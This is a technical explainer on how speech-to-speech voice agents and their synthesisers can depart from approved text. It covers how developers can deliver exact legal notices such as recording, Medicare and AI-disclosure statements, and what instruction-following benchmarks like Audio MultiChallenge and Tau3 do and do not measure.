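In that first version, the Talker received both the Thinker's text and its internal representations, the lists of numbers that the Thinker computes while producing each word. This would have made the text hard to edit, because if a filter had changed "Thursday" to "Friday", the representations would still have reflected "Thursday" and the Talker would have received conflicting inputs.

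Six months later, Alibaba removed the conflict. In *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Talker receives the words as ordinary text, along with features of the audio and images in the conversation. The developers argue that the text tokens carry the same information as the representations Alibaba dropped. They add that the separation lets outside modules, including safety filters, "intervene on the Thinker's textual output" and supply text to the Talker. The Thinker and Talker can also have their own system prompts, so a developer can set the style of the words and the style of the voice separately.

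This provides a point at which to check the text inside a system that Alibaba trains as a single model. The Talker receives the approved sentence, but it also has access to the conversation history and to features of the caller's speech. In the Qwen3-TTS experiment, a word planted in the transcript of a voice sample turned up in the model's speech, which is a reason to test whether the Talker's other inputs can leak into its speech in the same way.

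Checking the Thinker's text would add much less delay than checking Moshi's monologue, because the Thinker generates text far faster than anyone speaks. Alibaba calculates that Qwen3-Omni can produce its first sound after 234 milliseconds and that the Thinker generates 75 tokens per second. A 30-token reply takes eight to ten seconds to say, but the Thinker would finish generating it in 0.4 seconds, so holding back the whole reply for a check would add roughly 0.4 seconds plus the time for the check. These are theoretical figures for one conversation at a time. With six conversations sharing the hardware, the first sound takes 1.17 seconds and the Thinker slows to 53 tokens per second.

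Whether a developer can insert a filter depends on who runs the model. Alibaba released Qwen3-Omni's weights, but in March 2026 *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* found that the available software could run only the Thinker at a useful speed. With the standard open-source tools, the complete model took about 146 seconds to produce its first audio. Alibaba's cloud service took 702 milliseconds on average, but Alibaba runs both parts there, so a developer can change the text between them only if the service allows it.

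*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model, which Alibaba sells through its cloud service. The model keeps the Thinker and Talker but alternates text and speech tokens in one sequence, under a rule that stops the speech from running ahead of the text. If a reply has 10 text tokens and 40 speech tokens in total, the Talker can have produced at most 12 speech tokens by the time it has received three text tokens. Alibaba introduced the rule because the mismatch between text and speech token rates had made the Talker skip words, mispronounce them and read numbers ambiguously, which shows that a Talker doesn't always say what its Thinker wrote. The rule adds little delay, and Alibaba calculates that the first sound comes after 235 milliseconds for the smaller version of the model and 435 for the larger.

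*An LLM Is All You Need* (November 2026) applied a similar division to full-duplex conversation. Its talker takes the agent's text as a fixed input and never predicts text itself. The text runs 240 milliseconds ahead of the sound, so software that controlled the text stream could replace a word up to about a quarter of a second before the caller heard it. That is enough time to check words against a banned list, but not to check the meaning of a sentence. The talker tested also did not use the caller's audio, so it worked as a streaming synthesiser and could not match the caller's tone.

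### The half-cascade

A developer who can't intervene between a Thinker and its Talker can instead build a half-cascade, in which a separate synthesiser reads only the text that the developer's software passes to it. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* found Qwen3-Omni's Thinker fast enough to supply that text. The Thinker took 516 milliseconds to go from audio to text and replaced both the recogniser and the text model of a cascade.

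Commercial services support this design too. Developers can set OpenAI's Realtime API to return only text, either for a whole session or for a single reply. The shop could let the model speak directly in ordinary conversation but request text when the caller wants a refund, then check the answer before a synthesiser reads it out. The caller might notice the change of voice. OpenAI lists no text-only setting for GPT-Live, so a shop that wanted one would have to give up GPT-Live's full-duplex conversation.

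The delay varies widely. Bogavelli and colleagues included two half-cascades in their test of 12 voice agents. On turns without a tool call, Ultravox-Realtime responded in 1.4 seconds on average, close to the 1.0 to 1.3 seconds of the three speech-to-speech models. On turns with a tool call, it took 7.0 seconds, compared with 1.9 to 2.8 for the speech-to-speech models. The other half-cascade, which paired Gemini 3 Flash with a Gemini synthesiser, took 5.2 seconds without tools and 9.1 with them. Two systems are too few to show how fast the design is in general, but Ultravox's 1.4 seconds shows that a separate synthesiser need not add much delay. Ultravox uses the same synthesiser for both kinds of reply, so most of the extra time on tool calls must come from another part of the system.

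Synthesiser developers are reducing the remaining delay. *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes a synthesiser that can start speaking after a single text token, then alternates one token of text with 160 milliseconds of sound until the text runs out. This makes the text model almost as responsive as a built-in Talker, but a developer who wants to check full sentences still has to hold each one back until it has been checked. For text prepared in advance, the dots.tts developers recommend a different mode.

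A half-cascade loses expressiveness mainly in the reply. The model can detect that a caller is worried and choose gentler words, but the synthesiser receives only those words. Unless the developer also passes on an instruction about tone, it may read "I'm sorry, your parcel is lost" cheerfully. The Qwen3-Omni developers gave the Talker audio features partly for this reason, so that a spoken translation, for example, could keep the original speaker's rhythm and voice.

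### Is the transcript what the caller heard?

A developer who can't edit a model's text can often still read it. OpenAI's voice services supply an output transcript, a text version of the model's own speech, which the shop could search for the recording notice. But OpenAI tells GPT-Live developers who need a disclosure in particular words to "use the audio itself to check the wording". A correct transcript shows that the model chose the right words, but the audio may still contain different ones.

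A transcript's reliability depends partly on how it was produced. If the model wrote it before speaking, like Moshi's monologue, it records what the model was about to say and won't show a mispronounced code. If a recogniser produced it from the finished audio, it may show the mispronunciation, but it also contains the recogniser's mistakes. A developer outside OpenAI can't easily tell which kind GPT-Live supplies.

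Some mismatches are misreadings, which separate synthesisers also make. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) gives the example of "Polish" pronounced like "polish", which would look correct in a transcript. Other mismatches are skipped or repeated phrases, which occur when the network fails to track its position in the text.

Training data can also teach a model to produce text that doesn't match its speech. Kyutai trained Moshi on seven million hours of audio, most of it English speech, with transcripts written by Whisper, a speech recogniser. If Whisper left out an "um" or misheard a name, Moshi learned from text that didn't match the audio. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* notes that inaccurate transcripts in a synthesiser's training data lead to subtle mispronunciations and slurred speech.

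A model can even make sounds while its text stream is empty. Défossez and colleagues looked for this when they compressed Moshi to run on smaller computers. In one heavily compressed version, 3.1% of the stretches they examined contained background noise, though not speech, while the text stream contained only padding.

Interruptions cause a simpler kind of mismatch, because when a caller breaks in, the transcript may already contain words that the agent never said. The shop's records might show a complete recording notice for a call in which the caller heard only "We record". Bogavelli and colleagues had this problem because they logged the text sent to the synthesiser and not the audio that played, so they couldn't tell exactly where the speech had stopped. They labelled the likely interruptions so that the judging models wouldn't penalise agents for unspoken words.

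This is hard to reconstruct from GPT-Live's transcript, which arrives in fragments with approximate start and end times and has no marker for the end of a turn. OpenAI advises developers to track the transcript separately from the audio that played.

### How often the sound departs from the text

Bogavelli and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow made one of the few measurements on complete phone calls. Each agent handled 213 scenarios five times, for a total of 1,065 calls. The model Gemini 3 Flash then judged the audio of the agent's side of each call, marking turns as correct or incorrect. Each call's score is the share of turns marked correct.

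| Design | Agents | What the judge compared with the audio | Average score of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascaded pipeline | 7 | The text meant for the synthesiser, word for word | 0.913 to 0.989 |
| Half-cascade | 2 | The text meant for the synthesiser, word for word | 0.969 and 0.971 |
| Speech-to-speech | 3 | Names, codes and amounts from the caller's turns and the database | 0.977, 0.995 and 0.996 |

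The speech-to-speech models appear to do best, but their test was easier. The judge ignored any turn that contained no names, codes or amounts, so a model that misstated the returns policy in clear English could still get a perfect score here, although another part of the evaluation might catch the error. The judge also didn't see the models' own output transcripts, so the scores don't show how often those transcripts were wrong.

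An agent that scores close to 1 can still make errors in many calls. If it gets 98% of its turns right and the errors are independent, about 18% of ten-turn calls will contain at least one error. Most of the errors the judge flagged were in names and codes. GPT-Realtime-1.5, a speech-to-speech model from OpenAI, left the last digit off a ten-digit identification number and read 358607 as 35807. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live inserted the name Pavel into the middle of a visa petition number. The separate synthesisers made the same kinds of mistakes, and one repeatedly read the airport code LAX as "LEX".

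The choice of text model may matter as well. Two of the cascades used the same synthesiser, Voxtral, but different recognisers and text models. One scored 0.983 and the other 0.913, so the second had about five times as many faulty turns. The researchers don't explain the gap, but one text model may have written codes and numbers in a form that Voxtral reads less accurately.

The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with the reference labels on 89.1% of 147 test examples. Two linguists who listened to the same turns had an agreement score of only 0.75 out of 1, so even people find some of these errors hard to judge. The researchers also found a few false alarms, mostly next to interruptions, where the logs had recorded the wrong text.

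*TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese-language benchmark from China Telecom, measures the mismatch more directly by comparing each spoken language model's written reply with a recogniser's transcript of its spoken reply. Its consistency score is 1 minus the word error rate for English or the character error rate for Chinese. The score treats all words alike. If the text is "Yes, it left our warehouse on Thursday" and the voice says "Tuesday", one word in seven is wrong and the score is 0.86. Adding "just" before "left" would give the same score, though it would matter much less to the caller.

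*VocalBench-zh* (2025), another Chinese benchmark, compares each model's text and spoken replies by their individual speech sounds. Many models matched their text closely when they gave short factual answers, but several did noticeably worse on longer conversational replies, where they repeated phrases, left out fragments or stopped too early. This favours short answers, which the shop wants anyway.

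Length may not be the main cause, however. *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech* (2026) found that numbers, names and words borrowed from another language contributed more to synthesiser errors than sentence length did. In one example, the recogniser transcribed "newsletter" as "next time".

Automatic comparison is least reliable on numbers, which are often what the developer most needs to check. The same study found cases where the comparison counted a correctly read number as an error because the recogniser had written it in digits. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) had the same problem with speech from an OpenAI synthesiser. The researchers checked the clips with high error rates by hand and traced the errors to formatting, such as "$2.43" transcribed as "2 and 43 cents". A recogniser could also hide a real misreading by transcribing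 a likelier number than the one spoken.

For a disclosure or a price, the shop therefore needs people to listen to at least a sample of calls. GPT-Live can store a session and return a recording with the caller in one channel and the agent in the other. If the shop listened to 300 recordings and found the notice correct in all of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would be 20 calls a day if the shop takes 2,000.

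## Delivering greetings, disclosures and other fixed wording

Delivering a notice incorrectly on 20 calls a day matters most when the law requires the notice. A law can prescribe the exact wording or only the information the listener must receive.

### Duties of wording and duties of meaning

Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, prescribes exact wording for some messages and only the essential information for others. Independent marketers who sell only some of the Medicare plans offered by private insurers have to give callers a disclaimer. It begins, "We do not offer every plan available in your area," and then gives the number of organisations the marketer represents and the number of products they offer there. Ritter Insurance Marketing's *Insurance Agents as TPMOs*, a guide for these marketers, lists the disclaimer as "standardized content" under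 the federal regulation 42 CFR 422.2267(e)(41), so they have to use the government's text. For "model" content, the matching rule for drug plans, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a company to convey the vital information accurately but doesn't require it to copy the model text verbatim.

The disclaimer changed in 2026. In April CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, issued a rule that removes restrictions on when and how people can talk to insurance agents, according to its *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026). The Medicare Rights Center explains that marketers used to have to give the disclaimer within the first 60 seconds of a call, but can now give it at any time before they discuss a plan's benefits. The text no longer has to mention the state programmes that advise people on Medicare but must still give the Medicare website and telephone number, according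 to the insurance marketing company New Horizons (2026). Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026) gives 1 October as the date the marketing changes took effect.

A voice agent that sold these plans would have to fill in the right numbers for the caller's area and finish the disclaimer before it mentioned a benefit. If a caller opened with "Does it cover dental?" and the agent answered first, the disclaimer would come too late even if every word was correct.

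Under 15 USC 1692e(11), US debt collectors must disclose certain facts but can choose the wording. In its first communication, a collector has to disclose that it is trying to collect a debt and will use any information it obtains for that purpose. In later communications, it has to disclose that they come from a debt collector. An agent could therefore say, "I'm calling to collect a debt, and I'll use what you tell me to do that." It couldn't replace this with "I'm calling about your account," a softer phrase that a model with a friendly persona might choose. Many collectors use a stock sentence anyway, because their lawyers can review it once. A model that rephrases the disclosure on every call produces thousands of versions, and a debtor could challenge any of them.

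The European Union's AI Act also requires a disclosure without fixing its wording. Under Article 50, companies that provide AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Under the Act's timetable, the duty took effect on 2 August 2026. "Hello, I'm the shop's AI assistant" would normally be enough, as would many other sentences. An agent is more likely to break this rule by skipping its greeting and going straight to the caller's question than by rewording the disclosure.

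A company can also be liable for words that no law required it to say. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. It also linked to a page with Air Canada's policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. The airline refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

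The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and this chatbot answered in text, but the reasoning would apply equally to speech. Air Canada lost even though it had published its policy correctly, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. A shop that plays an accurate statement of its refund terms could lose in the same way if its agent later contradicts them.

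### Putting the sentence in the prompt

Writing a fixed sentence into the system prompt is the easiest way to get a model to say it, but also the least reliable. Microsoft's *ResponseCreateParams interface*, a reference page for the Voice Live service for building voice agents, describes instructions as guidance that is "not guaranteed to be followed". OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* includes a sample prompt that tells the model to read a passage "word for word once" and say nothing else, but the guide warns that the exact wording can vary when developers try its prompts.

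A greeting is even harder to deliver, because the model may not speak at all. GPT-Live has no command that makes it take a turn. jambonz's *OpenAI GPT Live*, a tutorial for connecting telephone calls to an early test version of the model, reports that when the greeting was in the instructions, the model waited for the caller to speak and the caller heard silence.

Google's guide to its Gemini Live service advises developers who want the model to speak first to include a prompt asking it to greet the user. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash Live API native audio*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer reports following this advice, but the model did not start the conversation. This is one complaint about an older model. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic accepts typed text during a voice session, so a developer can use it to prompt a greeting, but the model composes the reply.

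OpenAI's older Realtime API has a command that triggers a spoken reply, but the model still chooses the words. In *SIP Trunking + Realtime API Call Flow*, a developer who used this command for greetings reports that the agent sometimes greeted the caller twice and sometimes started late. If the caller spoke first, the agent sometimes answered in Chinese or Spanish. Another developer, in *Realtime API*, wanted the agent to say "Hello" and then introduce itself, but it said something irrelevant in between. These complaints show that a scripted opening can go wrong in several ways besides paraphrase, but only controlled tests can show how often this happens.

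### Sending GPT-Live text during a call

A developer can also send text to GPT-Live during a call. OpenAI provides three commands for this, and each takes up to 500 tokens of plain text.

| Command | What it is for | What the model should do with the text | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| session.instructions.append | Instructions from the developer's application | Change what it says or does, if necessary by breaking off its current speech | "Say the following notice exactly and in full" |
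| session.commentary.append | Information that the caller should hear | Say it aloud in its own words | "The jacket left our warehouse on Thursday" |
| session.thinking.append | Background facts | Keep it for later replies without announcing it | "The caller has already heard the recording notice" |

The commentary command is the wrong way to have the agent deliver a legal notice, because OpenAI trained the model to paraphrase commentary. Paraphrasing is useful in ordinary conversation, where the model can take a bare status and date from the shop's database and work them into a sentence that fits what the caller has just said.

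The model may repeat text from any of the three commands, including the thinking command, so OpenAI tells developers to send only what is suitable for the conversation and to keep passwords elsewhere.

The thinking command can also prevent remarks such as "let me check", which GPT-Live may make automatically when the shop's own software looks up an order. The software must send a thinking message, which can be empty, before the model generates the remark. The model may still speak for other reasons, so OpenAI advises developers who need guaranteed silence to have the application control playback.

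### A recording notice, step by step

Suppose the shop wants GPT-Live itself to say, "We record calls to train our staff." The shop's software opens a session and waits for the server to report that the session has started. The software then sends session.instructions.append, with text telling the model to say the notice immediately, exactly and in full before it responds to the caller. The software also has to keep sending the caller's audio, even if the caller is silent.

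The server then sends an acknowledgment, session.instructions.appended, when the session's clock reaches the estimated end of the added text. This acknowledges that the instruction was delivered to the model, which may not have started speaking by then. OpenAI also warns that the model may respond before it has used the whole update.

For the caller to hear the exact notice, four things have to happen. The instruction has to reach the model (D), the model has to speak the notice in some form (S), it has to use the exact words (W), and the application has to play all of them (L). The probability is

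P(D, S, W, L) = P(D) · P(S | D) · P(W | D, S) · P(L | D, S, W).

The acknowledgment is evidence only about the first factor, whether the instruction arrives. Suppose it always arrives and each of the other three factors is 99%. The caller would then hear the exact notice on about 97% of calls. If the shop took 2,000 calls a day, about 60 callers would not hear the exact wording, even though the shop's log would contain an acknowledgment for every call.

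The shop also can't easily tell when the notice ended. Over a WebSocket, one of the two kinds of connection that GPT-Live offers, the model's audio arrives in pieces with no timestamps and no signal that the speech is over. OpenAI tells developers to check both the generated audio and its playback before they record a disclosure as delivered. Unless the software holds the audio back, the caller hears any mistake before the check finds it, and the software can only prompt the model to try again.

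Sending the instruction later in the call can also interrupt the agent. If the shop asks for its refund terms to be read out while the agent is giving a delivery date, the caller may hear only half the date.

### A greeting that may never come

For greetings, OpenAI recommends giving GPT-Live the same instructions twice. The developer first includes them in the session's initial context as a message from the application, then sends them again through session.commentary.append once the session is running. The instructions should name the language, give the content of the greeting, and tell the model to begin immediately and then pause to listen. OpenAI warns that GPT-Live may still paraphrase the greeting, add words or remain silent.

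Paraphrasing, silence and extra words could each matter to a shop in the European Union. Suppose the shop asks for "Hello, I'm the shop's AI assistant. How can I help?" and the model says, "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The paraphrase omits the statement that the speaker is an AI, which is the only part of the greeting that the AI Act requires. If the model stays silent, the caller will probably say "Hello?" and ask a question, and the model may answer without ever mentioning that it is an AI. The model might also add that it can arrange a refund when the shop allows only its staff to do so.

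LiveKit, whose software can run GPT-Live, gives developers a way to detect the silence. Its generate_reply() function sends the greeting request as commentary. If the model hasn't started speaking after ten seconds, the software treats the request as refused and reports an error, so the developer's program can play something else. However, many callers will have spoken or hung up by the time the ten seconds are over. The function also doesn't check whether the greeting contained the right words.

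### Giving the text to a separate synthesiser

A separate synthesiser prevents the conversational model from changing the words. The voice-agent service from AssemblyAI, a speech-technology company, sends the developer's greeting straight to the synthesiser, so a developer who writes "Greet the user warmly" will hear the agent say exactly those words. The persona in the system prompt doesn't affect the greeting, so the developer has to write it in the right register.

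With Microsoft's Voice Live, a developer's software can send finished text as a "pre-generated assistant message". The service returns the text as synthesised speech and adds it to the conversation history as an assistant message. Microsoft's *How to add proactive messages to a Voice Live real-time voice agent* recommends this feature for greetings that must be predictable, including personalised ones such as "Welcome back, Lisa!" For more varied greetings, the guide suggests having the model write them.

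This gives the developer fixed wording and gives the model a record of what the caller has heard. If a caller responds to the shop's notice with "Train them to do what?", the model can use that record to identify what the question refers to. The synthesiser could still misread a name or a number. The feature was still in preview when Microsoft wrote the guide, and the company advised against using previews in production.

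Voice Live offers a similar choice for what an agent says while the caller waits. According to Microsoft's *How to build a voice agent*, a small language model can write these remarks during the call, or the service can pick one at random from the developer's list. A shop can use the list to keep its agent from saying "Good news, I've found it!" before the lookup has finished.

Microsoft's *How to use the Voice Live API* explains that developers can also choose one of Microsoft's synthetic voices for all of the agent's speech. The greeting and later replies should then sound like the same speaker. However, Microsoft says that instructions such as "talk quickly" may not affect these voices, so developers lose some control over how the agent speaks.

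LiveKit's say() function speaks a given text, but with GPT-Live it produces an error unless the developer attaches a separate speech synthesiser. Even then, the caller may hear two voices at once, because GPT-Live can start talking while the synthesiser is reading. GPT-Live also never receives the synthesiser's audio, so it has no record of what the synthesiser said.

LiveKit advises developers who need exact wording to use a cascaded pipeline instead. That makes sense for an agent that needs approved text throughout the call, such as one that reads out loan terms. For a single notice at the start, OpenAI's advice to play a clip is more proportionate, because switching to a cascaded pipeline means giving up full-duplex conversation to control the wording of one sentence.

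### Playing a clip

OpenAI recommends that the application play an audio clip when a developer needs exact wording or needs to know when playback has finished. The clip can be a recording of a person or speech synthesised in advance. Someone listens to the clip once to check it, and every caller then hears the same audio, without paraphrases by the model or misreadings by the synthesiser.

The simplest approach is to play the notice before connecting the model to the call. jambonz suggests this order when the wording must be exact, though its "say" command uses a synthesiser rather than a recording. GPT-Live can't interrupt the notice because it isn't connected yet. However, the agent will also miss anything the caller says during the notice. This hardly matters with a three-second notice, but the Medicare disclaimer takes about 15 seconds to read, long enough for a caller to give a name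 and ask a question.

The application can instead connect GPT-Live first, so that the model can listen while the clip plays. The model may then start to answer before the clip ends. Muting the caller's microphone won't prevent this, because GPT-Live can keep generating speech while its input is muted. The application has to keep the model's audio from reaching the caller until the clip ends.

The application then has to handle any speech the model generated in the meantime. If it discards a reply, the model may continue as though the caller had heard it. If it plays the reply late, the reply may no longer fit the conversation. The shop can instruct the model to stay quiet during the notice, which should make the problem rarer, but only the application can guarantee that the caller hears nothing else.

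### Voices, languages and changes to the text

A clip often has a different voice from the agent. Callers are used to recorded announcements at the start of a call, so the change is unlikely to bother them there. It is more jarring mid-conversation, such as when an agent is discussing a jacket and another voice reads out the refund terms.

The shop can make the recorded notices and the agent sound more alike. OpenAI lets developers create a custom voice from an approved recording, so one speaker could record the notices and also provide the agent's voice. The shop could also have GPT-Live say the notice in test sessions until it gets the words right, then cut the clip from the stored recording. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, can play a scripted greeting in place of the speech model's own. Only four of the ten voices Microsoft lists for these agents can match the voices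 of the phone system's own messages.

A recorded clip can have the wrong tone even when its voice matches the rest of the call. If the shop recorded its refund terms cheerfully, the clip will sound just as cheerful after a caller has spent five minutes complaining.

A clip's text is also fixed. The Medicare disclaimer contains two numbers that depend on where the caller lives. A marketer could prepare a clip for each combination and have someone listen to them all, or it could use a synthesiser during the call and accept a small risk of misreading. When the wording changed in October 2026, a marketer that wanted the shorter text would have had to prepare every clip again, but could have made the change by editing one line if it used a template.

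Fixed wording has to be prepared separately in each language. GPT-Live can switch to Spanish when the caller does, but an English clip will still play in English. In Copilot Studio, developers likewise have to supply translations of scripted messages, even though the speech model needs none. An opening notice needs a set language before the caller speaks. OpenAI suggests using the application's chosen language until then, so a Spanish-speaking caller may hear the recording notice in English and the rest of the call in Spanish. The shop's lawyers would need to decide whether that caller has received proper notice.

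### When the caller interrupts

If a caller says "Yeah, yeah, I know" while GPT-Live is reading a notice that the call is being recorded, the model determines whether to stop. Instructions can make it more likely to stop or carry on, but OpenAI says they don't give precise control over when it stops speaking. If the application plays the notice as a recorded clip instead, the developer has to write a rule for interruptions, such as playing the notice to the end, restarting it later, or stopping it and logging it as incomplete.

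If a caller interrupts a required disclosure, it is usually safest to play it to the end, though some callers will find that rude. If the caller interrupts a greeting, the application can stop playing it. In either case, the application can log how much of the clip it played. That log is better evidence of delivery than GPT-Live's transcript, which may contain words that never reached the caller. The shop still can't be sure from the log that a caller who was talking heard the disclosure, so it may want to play it again if the caller talked over it for long.

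The model's record of the conversation can also be wrong after an interruption. LiveKit explains that its software can stop playing GPT-Live's speech and save only the part the caller heard. But GPT-Live's context still contains the whole turn, and the developer can't correct it. The model may later refer to something the caller never heard, such as "the refund terms I just gave you".

Voice Live can shorten the history to match the audio, as ChipChat does. Microsoft says that when an application cuts off a reply at a given point, the service also deletes the text transcript. It can do this automatically after an interruption, but the setting is off by default.

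### Telling the model what the caller heard

After an audio clip plays, the caller has heard something that isn't in GPT-Live's context, so the agent may greet the caller a second time. If the caller asks, "Who listens to the recordings?", it may fail to identify which recordings the caller means.

If the clip played before the session began, the shop can put its text in the starting history as a message from the assistant, so the model can treat the notice as something it has already said. OpenAI allows up to 128 messages there, totaling at most 8,192 tokens. If the clip plays during a session, the software can send a note through session.thinking.append, such as "The caller has just heard this notice in full: We record calls to train our staff." If the caller interrupted the clip, the note should include the point where the clip stopped. Otherwise the agent may say it has already explained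 the refund terms when the caller heard only the first few words.

These notes improve the agent's answers but don't control them. The model might still repeat the notice or describe it wrongly.

The model may also lose the note during a long call. GPT-Live summarises older parts of the conversation in the background. When more than 90% of its context is in use, the service moves the call to a new copy of the voice model, which receives the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history. OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out older details.

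Transferring a caller between agents can have the same effect. LiveKit's software leaves text from the three commands out of the saved conversation. When one agent hands the call to another with different instructions, the software starts a new GPT-Live session from that saved conversation. A refunds agent could take over without any record that the caller heard the notice at the start. The shop's application should keep its own list of the clips each caller has heard and give it to every new session, so that the refunds agent doesn't repeat the notice or treat one that never played as heard.

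## How reliably speech models follow instructions about wording

A shop that asks a speech model to say a notice, instead of playing a recorded clip, can't be certain what its callers will hear and has to rely on the model's record of following instructions. Developers and testing companies publish instruction-following scores, which have risen quickly, but most don't measure whether particular words reached the listener.

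### What OpenAI claimed for gpt-realtime

When OpenAI released gpt-realtime in August 2025, it advertised the model as better at following developers' instructions, including instructions to read a disclaimer word for word on a support call. The model scored 30.5% on an audio version of MultiChallenge, a test of instruction following, up from 20.6% for OpenAI's December 2024 model.

MultiChallenge began as a test for written chatbots, in which the model continues a conversation of several turns and must take account of something the user said earlier. Developers make a spoken version by running the text through a synthesiser. *MiMo-Audio* (2025), a report on a speech model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes one such conversion, which left out conversations full of formulas, tables and web addresses. When a model answered in speech, a recogniser transcribed the answer and a language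 model graded the transcript. The grade is therefore based on the audio, but the grader looks for a suitable answer rather than a fixed sentence, so the score doesn't measure how often the model reads a disclaimer correctly.

OpenAI's later advice to play a clip when the wording has to be exact is more cautious than this advertising.

### Audio MultiChallenge

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, replaced the synthetic speech with recordings of people. Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025), in *Audio MultiChallenge*, describe 452 conversations with 47 speakers, who pause, ramble and correct themselves against ordinary background noise. The conversations test four abilities:

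- Instruction retention means keeping to rules the user set earlier. Some rules have conditions, such as changing the format of the answers once the user says a certain phrase.
- Inference memory means using a detail without a reminder, such as a nut allergy when the user asks for a dessert recipe. Sometimes the detail is only a sound, such as heavy rain in the background.
- Self-coherence means not dropping a correct statement just because the user doubts it.
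- Voice editing means following a correction made mid-sentence, as in "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six."

Self-coherence matters to the online shop because it affects what the agent promises. If the agent has correctly said that customers have 30 days to return a jacket, and a caller replies, "I'm sure it was six months," the agent should keep to 30 days. Gosai and colleagues found that models did worse at this in longer conversations, with the pass rate falling from 33.3% on shorter tasks to 20.0% on tasks with three to five minutes of user speech.

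Each model receives the same conversation, with the user's turns as audio and the assistant's as text, and produces only the final reply. A language model then checks the reply against a list of yes-or-no criteria, nearly four per conversation on average. The reply passes only if it meets all of them. The language model's decisions matched those of human graders 93% of the time.

Even when a model answers in audio, the judge grades the text the model produces with it, so the scores don't reflect mismatches between the text and the audio.

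The scores below come from Scale AI's *AudioMultiChallenge* leaderboard, except the score for GPT-Realtime-2, which comes from the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*.

| Model | Conversations passed, answering in audio | Conversations passed, answering in text |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-realtime (August 2025) | 20.4% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 24.3% | – |
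| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, without thinking | 26.8% | – |
| gpt-realtime-1.5 | 34.7% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, with thinking | 36.1% | – |
| GPT-Realtime-2, highest reasoning setting | 48.5% | – |

The 20.4% score for gpt-realtime is compatible with OpenAI's 30.5% because the two tests use different conversations. Scale AI also found that most models do better on synthetic speech than on real speech.

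OpenAI's speech models improved greatly between August 2025 and May 2026, when GPT-Realtime-2 ranked first among models answering in audio. The best model answering in text, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had scored 54.6%. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) reports a 13.8% gain over gpt-realtime-1.5, which must mean percentage points, since the relative improvement is about 40%.

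However, GPT-Realtime-2 scored 48.5% at its highest reasoning setting, which makes it spend the most time reasoning before it speaks and which few phone agents would use. OpenAI uses a low setting by default and recommends it for most voice agents. The model takes 1.12 seconds to produce its first sound at the minimal setting and 2.33 seconds at "high", one step below the highest. Reasoning can also affect the score considerably, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored more than nine points lower without it.

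The evidence is mixed on whether models are more accurate when they answer in text than in audio, a question that matters to developers choosing between a half-cascade and a speech-to-speech model. Scale AI concludes that text is consistently more accurate, but while the older OpenAI models lost two or three points in audio, gpt-realtime-1.5 gained almost five. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so all of these differences are uncertain. On instruction retention alone, gpt-realtime passed 32 of 120 conversations in text and 24 in audio, while GPT-4o Audio Preview passed 33 in text and 37 in audio.

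Google DeepMind (2026) confirms that Scale AI, rather than Google, ran the test of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. The results predate that model's successor, Gemini 3.8 Live. OpenAI launched GPT-Live-1 with scores for customer-service tasks, turn-taking and tool use, but none for Audio MultiChallenge.

### What a score of 48.5% means for a notice

Scale AI chose the test conversations because they were hard, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-Realtime-2 would get half of a shop's calls wrong. Contributors talked to GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro until the model failed, often following a plan designed to expose a weakness. The test includes only conversations that ended in such a failure. A request to read one sentence aloud at the start of a call is much easier than most of the requests in the test.

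Audio MultiChallenge also differs from the shop's problem in that the user sets the rules by speaking, whereas the shop writes its rules in the system prompt or sends them during the call. The test's criteria concern what a reply has to contain, so a paraphrase can usually pass.

The scoring does resemble the shop's problem in one respect, since a single omission means failure in both. When gpt-realtime answered in audio, it met 63% of the criteria on average but passed only 20.4% of the conversations, because it had to meet every criterion to pass. Similarly, if the agent says "We record calls to train staff," it has left out only one word in seven, but the notice is no longer the one the lawyers approved.

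A better score on this test is still useful to the shop, because a model that keeps following its rules and doesn't contradict itself is less likely to make up a returns policy five minutes into a call. But the score is evidence about the content of the model's replies, and only weak evidence about whether it will recite a sentence word for word.

### Completing the task and saying the words

Tau3, the test on which GPT-Live-1 ranked first, bases its main score on simulated customer-service calls about flights, shopping and telephone accounts. A separate part has 97 banking tasks. Tau3 measures whether the agent completed the customer's task. In tests of this kind, a program typically compares the records at the end of the call with what they should contain.

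A shop needs an agent that completes tasks correctly and uses the approved wording, but it can't infer one ability from the other. If a caller wants a refund for a blue jacket, an agent can succeed at the task by entering the right refund, even if it promises the money by Friday when the approved wording is "up to ten working days". Another agent could read every notice perfectly and still fail the task because it refunded the wrong jacket.

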